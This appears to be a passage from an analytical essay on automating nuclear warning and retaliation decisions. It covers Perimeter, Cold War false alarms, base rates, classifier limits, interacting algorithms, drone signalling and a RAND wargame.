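The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. When Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey hoped "to God the Soviets were more sensible than that". WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a passage in which Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, Zheleznyakov, say the system was there to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, whether or not the Americans know about the system.

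Suppose a radar reports an attack, and the leader thinks it is real with probability p. He counts starting a nuclear war by mistake as a loss of 100, and failing to answer a real attack as a loss of 20. If he waits and the attack is real, his forces still manage to retaliate with probability s. He should launch at once only if

20 · p · (1 − s) > 100 · (1 − p)

If s is 20%, he should launch only when he is more than about 86% sure that the attack is real. If Perimeter raises s to 90%, that threshold rises to about 98%. These figures are invented, but a more reliable second strike always raises the threshold.

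Launch on warning can have a similar effect at an earlier stage. Podvig notes that it removed some of the incentive to strike first, because even vulnerable missiles could escape an attack. It required greater reliance on radar, and Perimeter could reduce that reliance by letting a leader wait for explosions.

Perimeter could calm a leader only if he trusted it. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that the best-informed Soviet leaders favoured striking first because they didn't believe their command system, launchers and missiles could survive an attack and respond effectively. A leader who thought s was still 20% with Perimeter switched on would have been no calmer. Yarynich, who had spent years making the system work, also had a motive to see it as a safety device.

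### Do leaders refuse to tie their hands?

In *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) argues that states avoid tying their hands, and he expects governments to refuse to let computers, including those with AI, decide to start wars. In *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, he concludes that no state has given a computer this power, including the Soviet Union with Perimeter.

Surikov's testimony supports him in the case where a leader should mind losing flexibility least, because there is little left to gain from it once nuclear weapons have destroyed Moscow. If Akhromeev refused an automatic trigger even for that situation, he would hardly have accepted one to protect a port. However, Surikov didn't say why Akhromeev refused. He may have distrusted the sensors without objecting to automation in principle.

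Predelegation fits the thesis less well, since Eisenhower did give up some control in advance. But he gave it to people who could still decide not to launch, and he kept the arrangement secret, so he wasn't using it to convince Moscow that he couldn't back down.

The secret instructions to American commanders fit poorly with Schelling's view of the Cold War crises, in which Berlin was a tripwire and Cuba was brinkmanship. If Soviet troops had overrun the Berlin garrison, commanders could have used nuclear weapons against those troops, but they had no authority to attack Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack. The National Security Archive concludes that presidents wanted to stop an incident over Berlin from automatically becoming a general nuclear war. A president who wanted to exploit the risk of losing control is unlikely to have secretly reduced that risk.

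Reiter (2025), in *Brinkmanship*, goes further and finds that leaders carefully controlled the risk of escalation over Berlin, the Taiwan Straits and Cuba. He adds that inadvertent escalation to war has almost never happened since 1945. That record is better evidence of what leaders wanted than of how much danger they were in. If ten nuclear crises had each carried a 2% chance of war, the chance of getting through all ten without war would still have been about 82%.

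In Cuba, events did escape the leaders' control. The US Air Force test-fired an intercontinental missile during the crisis. Somebody also shot down an American U-2 spy plane, although Khrushchev had given strict orders not to provoke the Americans. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Fyoder Burlatsky* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1987), Burlatsky said he had heard both that Soviet troops did it and that Cubans did, and called the episode a riddle. Reiter denies that Kennedy or Khrushchev created danger on purpose, and neither event shows that they did. But the risk could still put pressure on Khrushchev as long as he knew he couldn't fully control it. So Reiter may well be right about what the two leaders intended, and Schelling may well also be right about why Khrushchev gave way.

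### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

In August 2019 the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin suggested building roughly the kind of system that Reiter thinks no state will build. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) argued that a president might soon have too little time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes and submarine missiles about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six minutes.

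They discussed three options that didn't need AI. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could station weapons close to its adversaries, so that they had equally little time to respond and a reason to negotiate. The remaining option was an AI system that would detect an attack, select the matching response from those the president had chosen in advance, and direct the forces to carry it out.

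Lowther and McGiffin admitted that AI was "no panacea" and that choosing among the options wasn't their main concern. Their system would still have been more dangerous than Perimeter in one respect because, as Field pointed out, it might not have waited for a nuclear explosion. A sensor error that Perimeter would have ignored could therefore have started a war.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the new Russian weapons hadn't changed much. Hypersonic gliders are slower than ballistic missiles over long distances, so they give leaders more warning. Russia's Poseidon torpedo can't reach an air base in Nebraska, and submarines could already threaten Washington with cruise missiles during the Cold War. O'Brien also expected an enemy to feed the AI false data before a crisis and attack its sensors and communications during one. He preferred mobile command posts, mid-air refuelling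 for the president's aircraft, and letters telling submarine commanders what to do if their government had been destroyed. Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, favoured giving the president the option to respond later instead of relying on a launch during the attack.

Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Estonia experiments with Schwartz, told Field that a country that can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack can accept some loss of warning time. Lowther and McGiffin objected that such a country would already have suffered a first strike. But launching faster doesn't stop missiles already in the air, so their system could save American lives only by deterring the attack. It would have to deter an enemy that American submarines at sea hadn't already deterred.

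### Who would be tempted?

A state without such submarines has more reason to consider automation. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted to automate than states that trust their second strike. He thinks the same logic could explain Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers, since Russia sees its conventional forces as inferior to America's and may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

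The Cold War cases partly fit this argument. The United States predelegated when it feared a surprise attack on Washington, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter when it feared decapitation. But both apparently still relied on people who had been given authority in advance. Predelegation is also much simpler than building an automatic launch system, and Feaver and Geers describe it as essentially free compared with communications that could survive anything. Arceneaux argues, however, that delegating to lower-level commanders early in a crisis endangers stability. Still, a weak second strike doesn't by itself explain why a government would automate the decision to retaliate rather than delegate it to a commander.

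A dictator who fears a coup might automate retaliation rather than predelegate it, because predelegation gives nuclear weapons to the people who could overthrow him. Horowitz adds that such a ruler may fear that soldiers will disobey a launch order. North Korea seems the state most likely to automate for these reasons. A law it passed in 2022 calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command system, but doesn't specify whether an officer or a machine would launch it.

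An enemy's AI could add to the temptation to automate retaliation by making missile launchers and submarines easier to find. Horowitz doubts that this will be simple, because an attacker would have to track every mobile launcher at once, pass the locations to its own weapons and hit the launchers before they moved. But a government that wrongly believes its launchers are exposed still has the same motive to automate.

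## Does automation make accidental escalation more likely?

If Corva lets a computer launch missiles based on sensor data, a false alarm could start a war that neither government wants. False alarms are routine. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have been a threat to North America, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). None was an attack. Four of the alarms led to a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A decaying rocket body caused one of these four, a Soviet training launch caused another, and the warning system's own computers caused the other two.

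### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air and missile defence command, showed a mass attack, including more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Test software simulating a Soviet attack had somehow got into the live warning display. Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House file, contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Jimmy Carter. NORAD's computers passed the warning to other command centres automatically, but officers there also had direct feeds from the satellites and radars. Within a minute they noticed that these sensors were working normally and had detected no attack.

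If the missiles had been real, the first could have landed in about 15 minutes. Brown wrote that officers took less than six minutes to establish that the warning was false, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says eight. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), later reported that investigators couldn't reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

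An AI agent could also mistake real weapons for simulated ones. If Corva tested an agent in a simulated war and a misconfigured link connected it to real launchers, the agent might send a real order, believing it was part of the test.

A computer chip that cost less than 50 cents caused the false alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD constantly checked its lines to the other command centres by sending a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing zeros with twos at random. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the night minute by minute. At 2.25 a.m. the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. About two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared,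 then showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. Later the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

Officers had good reason to doubt the warning, because satellites and radars had detected nothing, the missile numbers followed no sensible pattern, and displays at different command centres showed different attacks. Hart and Goldwater report that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. Even so, the alert lasted 33 minutes, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. Three days later, when NORAD ran the same equipment again to find the fault, the false missiles reappeared and Strategic Air Command again ordered its crews to start their engines.

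Stanislav Petrov had less evidence in September 1983. A Soviet satellite system that had entered service the year before reported one American missile launch, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov had no confirmation from radar or telescopes. He had learned in briefings that an American attack would be massive, and he knew that the system had flaws. He reported a false alarm, though according to the British think tank Chatham House he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50-50. He decided in less than five minutes according to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001), while the website Russia Matters says that he had ten. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana probably caused the false alarm.

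On 25 January 1995 Russian warning radar correctly detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights, but its radar signature resembled that of an American Trident submarine missile. Norway had sent a letter about the launch a month earlier, but it apparently never reached the radar operators. They had to wait to see where the rocket was going. Russian accounts say this took only minutes, and the rocket fell into the sea after 24 minutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile*. President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. In Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the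 next day.

Petrov was reassured that the warning showed only five missiles. In 1995, what looked like a single missile alarmed Russia because an explosion high in the atmosphere could have blinded its radars before a larger attack. A small number of missiles can therefore count for or against an attack, depending on which kind of attack the observer is considering. If Corva's programmers used Petrov's reasoning to make their system ignore any warning of fewer than ten missiles, Meren could use a single missile to blind Corva's radars.

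### How much an alert proves

How much Corva should trust an alert depends partly on how likely an attack was before the alert. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000. Corva's warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of days without one. In a million days there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99. On the other 999,900 days it would give about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 1,099 alerts, or 9%, would be for real attacks.

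In a crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day might rise to 1 in 100. Over a million such days, the system would detect 9,900 of the 10,000 attacks and raise 990 false alarms. About 91% of alerts would now be real, even though the sensors are no better than before.

How sure Corva should be of an attack after an alarm therefore depends mostly on its starting estimate, or prior. Corva can count false alarms on quiet days, but it has no good way to measure the chance that Meren will attack tomorrow. If its analysts put that chance at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000, an alarm will make them 91% sure of an attack when they should be 9% sure. In the earlier Perimeter example, a leader who expected to lose most of his forces should have launched once he was more than about 86% sure. The analysts' mistake alone would take him past that point. If an automatic launch system had the same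 threshold and was programmed to assume a 1 in 100 chance of attack during a crisis, the first false alarm of any crisis would start a war.

In 1983, Soviet leaders may have overestimated the chance of an American first strike even before any particular warning arrived. Two years earlier, the KGB had begun Operation RYaN, a search for signs that the United States was preparing such a strike. A search driven by political fear can produce evidence that seems to justify the fear. Chatham House describes RYaN's reports as often inflated, and says they increased the appetite for more.

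A crisis can also make false alarms more frequent, because both sides move forces and may jam each other's radars. If the false-alarm rate rises tenfold, to 1%, an alert is real only half the time even when the 1 in 100 estimate is right. Estimates can also err in the other direction. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real alert.

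Checking a second sensor helps a great deal. Suppose Corva has another sensor with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first's. If the second sensor detects nothing during a crisis, the probability that the attack is real falls from 91% to about 9%. If it also reports an attack in peacetime, the probability rises from 9% to 99%. Officers made roughly this check in 1979 and 1980. But it works only if the sensors go wrong for different reasons. A cloud that causes a false alarm on a satellite won't cause one on a radar. But test software that feeds both displays would make both show the same false attack.

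### No attacks to learn from

Machine learning could reduce the error rates, but Corva would struggle to show that it had. To be 95% confident that false alarms happen on fewer than 0.1% of quiet days, Corva would need about 3,000 quiet days in a row without a false alarm, which is a little over eight years. To show with the same confidence that the system misses fewer than 1% of attacks, Corva would need to test it on about 300 attacks and detect them all, but no country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so there are no real attacks to test it on.

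Simulated attacks can't fully fill this gap. They are based on what their designers expect an attack to look like, so a classifier could score 99% on them and still miss a real attack that Meren had planned in a way the designers didn't expect. More simulations wouldn't fix this if they were based on the same expectations.

Petrov's satellites illustrate how a system can fail on something unfamiliar, though their software was much older than modern machine learning. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports that Soviet engineers had the satellites view the American missile fields from a shallow angle, so that the atmosphere would absorb stray infrared light. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the clouds and one satellite lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. A classifier trained on data from the other months would have had no examples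 of this. If its only labels were "missile" and "background", it might well have chosen "missile", because a sudden bright spot over a missile base resembles a launch more than an ordinary cloud.

A confidence score gives little protection in such a case. It usually reflects how far an input falls from the boundary the classifier has learned, and an input unlike anything in the training data can still fall far from that boundary. Engineers can add a separate test for unfamiliar inputs, but they have to decide how unfamiliar an input must be to fail it, and a real first strike would also be unfamiliar.

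An opponent can exploit these weaknesses. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports that many experts at RAND workshops worried about adversaries hacking a system, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs. Meren might poison the data by slipping in mislabelled examples years in advance, so that the finished classifier treats a particular pattern as harmless. It might manipulate the inputs by launching decoys that the classifier mistakes for warheads. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points to extensive evidence that adversaries can still manipulate frontier systems.

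Meren would rarely want Corva to see a nuclear attack that isn't happening, since Corva might retaliate. Meren has more reason to hide a real attack, or to cause so many false alarms that Corva stops believing them. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar possibility in 1980, when they asked whether officers could have handled a real attack after a burst of stray data. But a third country or a terrorist group might want Corva and Meren to fight.

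Deception can also make war less likely. One of the RAND groups argued that states could fool an enemy's AI into losing track of their missile launchers. Their second-strike capability would then be more secure, so they would have less reason to launch early.

### When machines answer each other

So far only Corva has had a computer. Suppose both sides let software decide when to disperse mobile launchers. Corva's software sends out three launchers for every two that Meren sends out. Meren's sends out four for every five of Corva's. Because Meren's software always responds with fewer launchers than Corva has sent out, its designers could reasonably call it cautious.

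A false alarm now makes Corva disperse 10 launchers. Meren replies with 8, Corva with 12 and Meren with about 10. Each exchange is 20% larger than the one before, and after five of them Corva has about 100 launchers on the road. If Meren's software had sent out only two launchers for every five of Corva's, the exchanges would have shrunk and Corva would have stopped at about 25. The crisis grows if the two sides' response ratios multiply to more than 1 (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2) and shrinks if they multiply to less (1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6). Neither government can work this out from its own software, because each keeps its rule secret from the other.

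Journalists worried about something like this after the 1980 alarms and asked Pentagon officials what would happen if Soviet duty officers saw the American bombers preparing and raised their own alert. According to the National Security Archive, one official wouldn't rule out a chain reaction and said "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

Stock markets provide a real example of interacting software. On 6 May 2010 a large trader used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. According to a report the two American market regulators published that September, the algorithm was set to account for 9% of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more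 than before. Their trading raised the volume, so the first algorithm sold faster. The futures price fell more than 5% in under five minutes. The exchange's computers then automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

The crash shows that programs which each follow a sensible rule can together produce a result that none of their designers wanted. It is a weaker guide to how a military crisis would go. Trading programs act in milliseconds, while missile launchers have to drive out of their garages, so somebody has time to notice. But the exchange could pause everyone's trading at once, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. No authority could pause both Corva's and Meren's forces, and nobody can cancel a missile strike after it happens. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), the director of the Arms Control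 Association proposes that nuclear states discuss automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. These would be closer to the exchange's pause, but each government would have to trust the other to install them.

Speed matters because delay has helped limit past conflicts. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think the Cold War's proxy wars stayed limited partly because leaders had hours to decide. They also warn that failures become harder to predict when many different AI systems and people interact.

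### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries twice shot down friendly aircraft. In March a Patriot hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the accident, the system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado didn't answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. In April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system classified it as a ballistic missile.

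A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, explained in 2005 how rare errors could cause friendly-fire deaths. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties over some 60 Patriot batteries, so the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Over that many observations, a system that makes one fatal mistake per million would make several. Enemy aircraft hardly flew at all, so the base rate of real targets was very low, and anything that looked like an enemy aircraft was almost certainly friendly.

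The panel also found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. A person approved the launch that killed the Tornado crew, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, probably played a part. The army had reason to design the procedures this way, because they were meant for heavy missile attacks, in which waiting could be fatal. Patriots also intercepted Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same war.

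Nuclear warning systems track far fewer objects than a Patriot battery does, and their operators usually have more than a minute to decide. But those operators have less experience with real attacks, and a mistake could kill far more people.

### The case for automation

Better software could make accidental war less likely. If Corva's classifier cut false alarms from 0.1% of quiet days to 0.01%, about half of peacetime alerts would be real, instead of 9%. Such an improvement is realistic because engineers have plenty of data on events that aren't attacks. Forden and colleagues report that by 2000 Russia had more than 15 years of records of natural phenomena to use in designing new warning systems.

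Software might also have handled the 1980 alarms better than the officers did. They could see that the sensors had detected nothing, but they still had the bombers start their engines. Afterwards Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's before alerting the bombers. A computer could have made the comparison in well under a second. Podvig finds no good explanation for the incident's length, but suspects that the operators felt bound by checklists that didn't let them say they distrusted the display.

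People also make mistakes when their computers are working properly. Less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet ground controllers mistook a Korean airliner for an American surveillance plane and ordered a fighter pilot to shoot it down. The pilot had reported flashing lights on the aircraft, but this caused no concern on the ground. All 269 people on board died. An AI adviser, which wouldn't have been tired or afraid, might have flagged the lights as unusual for a spy plane. Geist and Lohn note that such an adviser could increase stability by reducing human error, if its makers could show that it worked.

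The near misses may also have been further from nuclear war than they seemed. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980, because people evaluated the false data correctly and no irrevocable step followed. Starting the engines was a precaution, and an attack would have required many more steps. Podvig makes a similar point about the Petrov incident in Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025). The alert went to higher command centres automatically, but "nobody would've pressed the button," he says, because he thinks Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions on their own soil. Russia's military also insisted that its system had worked as intended in 1995, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*.

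This strongly supports using AI to detect attacks and cross-check sensors, but gives little support for letting it launch anything. The safeguards that worked were independent sensors, several layers of command and people willing to wait, and an automatic launch system would remove at least two of them. A computer that compared two sensors would have rejected the 1980 alarms, but someone would have had to anticipate that fault. After the first alarm, NORAD installed a software fix meant to catch the same error, but it failed to stop the second alarm.

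### Near misses and wars

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, has the best-known reply to the claim that near misses prove the safeguards work. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he treated the false alarms as "normal accidents", a term for failures that are bound to happen sometimes in systems with many closely linked parts. Designers can't foresee every combination of faults, and a safety measure adds parts that can themselves fail. An example is the line-check message of 1980, which NORAD had added to make sure a real warning would get through.

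Sagan also thinks that organisations learn badly from such accidents. In the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, defence officials blamed a cheap chip or someone who had loaded the wrong tape, when the alarms were symptoms of deeper problems in the design of the command system. The outcome could have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if a political crisis had made officers more nervous. In the base-rate calculation, the prior probability of an attack would then have been much higher when the same false alarm arrived.

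Reiter finds almost no inadvertent wars since 1945. That count covers deliberate acts that the other side misread rather than false alarms, but no false alarm has ever started a nuclear war.

As in the earlier example of ten nuclear crises, a risk can be real even when no disaster has happened. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war had been 1% a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the chance of getting through the 77 years since then without one would still have been about 46%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been about 93%. The absence of such a war is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk, which isn't enough to settle an argument between people whose initial estimates were very different. But it is strong evidence against a risk of 10% a year.

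Sagan's evidence has the opposite weakness. A long list of false alarms shows that the first safeguard often fails, but not how often all the safeguards would fail together. Nobody knows whether the share of serious false alarms that officers catch is closer to 99.9% or 99.999%. Over a hundred such alarms, the first rate would mean about a 10% chance of a disaster, and the second about 0.1%.

The entire record also comes from systems in which a person could apparently still refuse to launch, so Corva can't use it to estimate how often a fully automatic system would start a war by mistake. Corva could run such a system for years without connecting it to the missiles and record each time it would have launched. This would show how often the system would launch by mistake in peacetime, but much less about how it would behave in a crisis with Meren, because there might be only one or two crises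 to learn from.

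## What happens to signals when machines send, read or answer them?

On the second night of the island crisis, Corva's president sent nuclear launchers out of their garrisons to protect them. Meren's satellites detected the launchers, and a duty officer had to decide whether Corva was making a threat, taking a precaution or preparing to strike first.

Meren can learn something about Corva's resolve from the move only if somebody in authority chose it, it carries a cost or risk that a bluffing government would avoid, and Meren reads it as Corva meant it. People misread signals even when no machines are involved. The Department of Defense (2014) recorded an example in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. The Chinese side moved DF-31 missiles out of garrison to protect them. The American side took this for a deliberate show of resolve and sent ballistic missile submarines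 out of port. China then moved its own missile submarines into the Bohai Sea as a signal to the Americans, but the Americans received no intelligence about the move.

### Sending a machine instead of a crew

Schelling's tripwire in West Berlin worked because a Soviet attack would have killed American soldiers. Robots would make a weaker tripwire. Suppose Meren wants to protect a second island, which is worth 1 to Corva, and a conventional war would be worth −5 to Corva. If Meren stations 200 soldiers there, Corva sees a 40% chance that Meren would go to war over their deaths. Attacking is then worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 to Corva, so it doesn't attack. If Meren stations 200 armed robots instead, Corva puts the chance of war at 10%. Attacking is then worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, so Corva attacks.

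The robots are safer if the clash is a mistake. If a Corvan officer opens fire without orders, the chance of war is 10% with robots and 40% with soldiers.

Real governments seem to react less strongly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) uses this contrast to introduce the theory that drones can keep a crisis from escalating.

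The best-known American case is from 20 June 2019, when Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk drone that cost about $130 million. The World (2022) notes that tensions were already high because Trump had withdrawn from the nuclear deal with Iran. Trump pointed out that "we had nobody in the drone" and said that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The United States answered with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike. Trump may have had other reasons to avoid a war with Iran, so we can't know whether he would have responded differently if a pilot had been on board.

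Lin-Greenberg got closer to doing so with wargames. He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them into seven teams to play American military planners. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan.

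All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, while none of the four that lost a drone did. Those four proposed steps such as condemning Katunia at the United Nations, sending fighters to escort later drone flights and raising the alert level of American forces. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams had just been more aggressive than the rest, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance of random assignment giving exactly those three the crewed plane.

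The discussions help explain the difference. Players who lost the drone joked about it, and one suggested sending Katunia a bill. That player's team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". But three of the four drone teams worried about looking weak, so they didn't dismiss the loss entirely.

Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths can't fully explain the difference.

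The results are weaker evidence about other kinds of loss. The Predator was cheap and near retirement, and one player thought Katunia was "helping us out" by getting rid of it. The players were Americans advising a commander, not politicians who had to face voters, and they responded to a single shootdown. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated attacks on drones to provoke stronger responses, especially from a country that has few drones.

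Lin-Greenberg also found, in another wargame, that players may be readier to shoot down a drone if they expect little retaliation. Restraint after the loss of a drone may therefore invite more attacks. In the island example, Meren would face the same overall risk of war if the robots attracted four times as many attacks as the soldiers. In his later book, Lin-Greenberg argues that drone operations are less likely to escalate into wider conflicts, but he told MIT News in November 2025 that drones are also widening the range of situations in which leaders use force. Whether drones raise or lower the overall risk of war depends on which effect is larger, and this could differ between disputes.

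Uncrewed forces can deter without serving as a tripwire. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) describes growing American interest in cheap uncrewed systems that could help defeat an attempt to seize Taiwan. Systems able to sink most of an invasion fleet might deter the invasion even if nobody would go to war to avenge them, though Chinese leaders would still have to believe that Washington would order the systems to fire. Because drones are cheap and carry no crew, a threat to keep sending them after losses can also be more credible. Corva might doubt that Meren would send a fourth crewed patrol after losing three, but it would have less reason to doubt that Meren would send a fourth drone.

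Governments also haven't agreed on what attacking a machine means. In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone, which it called a "hazard to navigation", and the United States called the seizure unlawful. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* uses the incident to show how unclear the thresholds are. Existing rules don't settle the matter. According to Breaking Defense, some require precautions that an uncrewed vessel can't take, such as keeping a lookout on duty. If Corva seizes one of Meren's drones as a mild warning, Meren might see it as an attack on a warship.

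### Reading a signal by pattern

Corva might use software to judge whether Meren is preparing for war. The software could look for missile units leaving their bases, hospitals clearing beds and civilians leaving the border. But a government that wants to make a threat believable will do many of the same things. As Slantchev pointed out, mobilisation works as a signal because it is expensive, but the spending also improves the odds of winning a war. A classifier that labels Meren's mobilisation "preparation for attack" is therefore partly right, but it may miss that Meren will stand down if Corva leaves the island.

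Attempts to calm a crisis are just as easy to misread. In an example from The Japan Times (2023), a government evacuates civilians as a precaution but appears to be preparing to fight. A government that holds back its mobile weapons to show restraint may make an ally feel abandoned.

A pause is even harder to interpret because there is little to observe. Suppose Corva thinks there is a 30% chance that Meren wants to end the fighting. If Meren does, there is an 80% chance that it will hold fire for a day. If it doesn't, there is still a 50% chance of a quiet day, because its crews need to reload. After a quiet day, Corva should raise its estimate only to about 41%. A telephone call or a public offer could raise it much further, but software that tracks only launches and vehicles can't take either into account.

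More training data won't fully solve this. Governments often get a signal noticed by doing something unusual, so the past may contain few similar examples. Those examples also lack reliable labels, because historians still argue about what leaders meant by moves they made decades ago. A language model could consider the speech, the telephone call and the missing launches together and suggest explanations that a tired analyst had overlooked, but it couldn't check which one was true.

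Software can also make bluffing easier. If Corva learns that Meren's classifier estimates an opponent's resolve by counting vehicles near the coast, it can send empty trucks. Human analysts are fooled by decoys too, but they may ask why the trucks have no fuel convoy. An input designed to fool the classifier might look ordinary to the people checking it.

A forged video could convince Meren's government that Corva's president had ordered an attack. Once forgeries are common, the president could also dismiss a real recording as fake. This would weaken public threats, because a leader faces an audience cost for backing down only if voters believe he made the threat. A leaked recording of a private meeting would be much easier to disown than a live address to parliament.

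An essay in War on the Rocks argues that disinformation, speed and vulnerable networks make the kind of crisis Schelling described more random. The added randomness wouldn't necessarily give either side more leverage, because brinkmanship puts pressure on an opponent who can roughly judge the risk. Neither government can easily judge how many officials in the other capital believe a forged video.

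AI could make other signals clearer. In the 2014 simulation, better analysis of satellite images or sonar might have revealed the Chinese submarines that the Americans missed. Software can compare a movement with years of routine activity, so that a regular exercise causes less alarm. Before Corva disperses its launchers, its staff could ask a language model how Meren might misread the move, then telephone Meren to rule out the worst interpretation.

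People sometimes reject correct information from a machine. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Identifying an aircraft is much easier than working out why a government sent it, so AI seems likely to help most with questions about what an object is and where it is going.

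### RAND's game of thinking machines

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND ran a wargame set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all had large numbers of AI and autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, has described how the game unfolded.

In a wargame reported by RAND, China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States and Japan held a large exercise around the disputed Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous. RAND reports that players used such settings to signal resolve and commitment, but China only watched. That isn't surprising, because a ship with autonomous defences looks much like one whose officers must approve each shot.

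China then followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of the move. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. China fired missiles at both fleets, which withdrew out of range. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

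China had relied heavily on AI to make decisions but still had people on its submarines. The United States and Japan had mostly kept people in charge of decisions and put machines on the front line. RAND concluded that China's arrangement was more dangerous because machines made the choices and people died from the response. The American and Japanese arrangement was less likely to cause escalation, but it left the two countries reacting to China.

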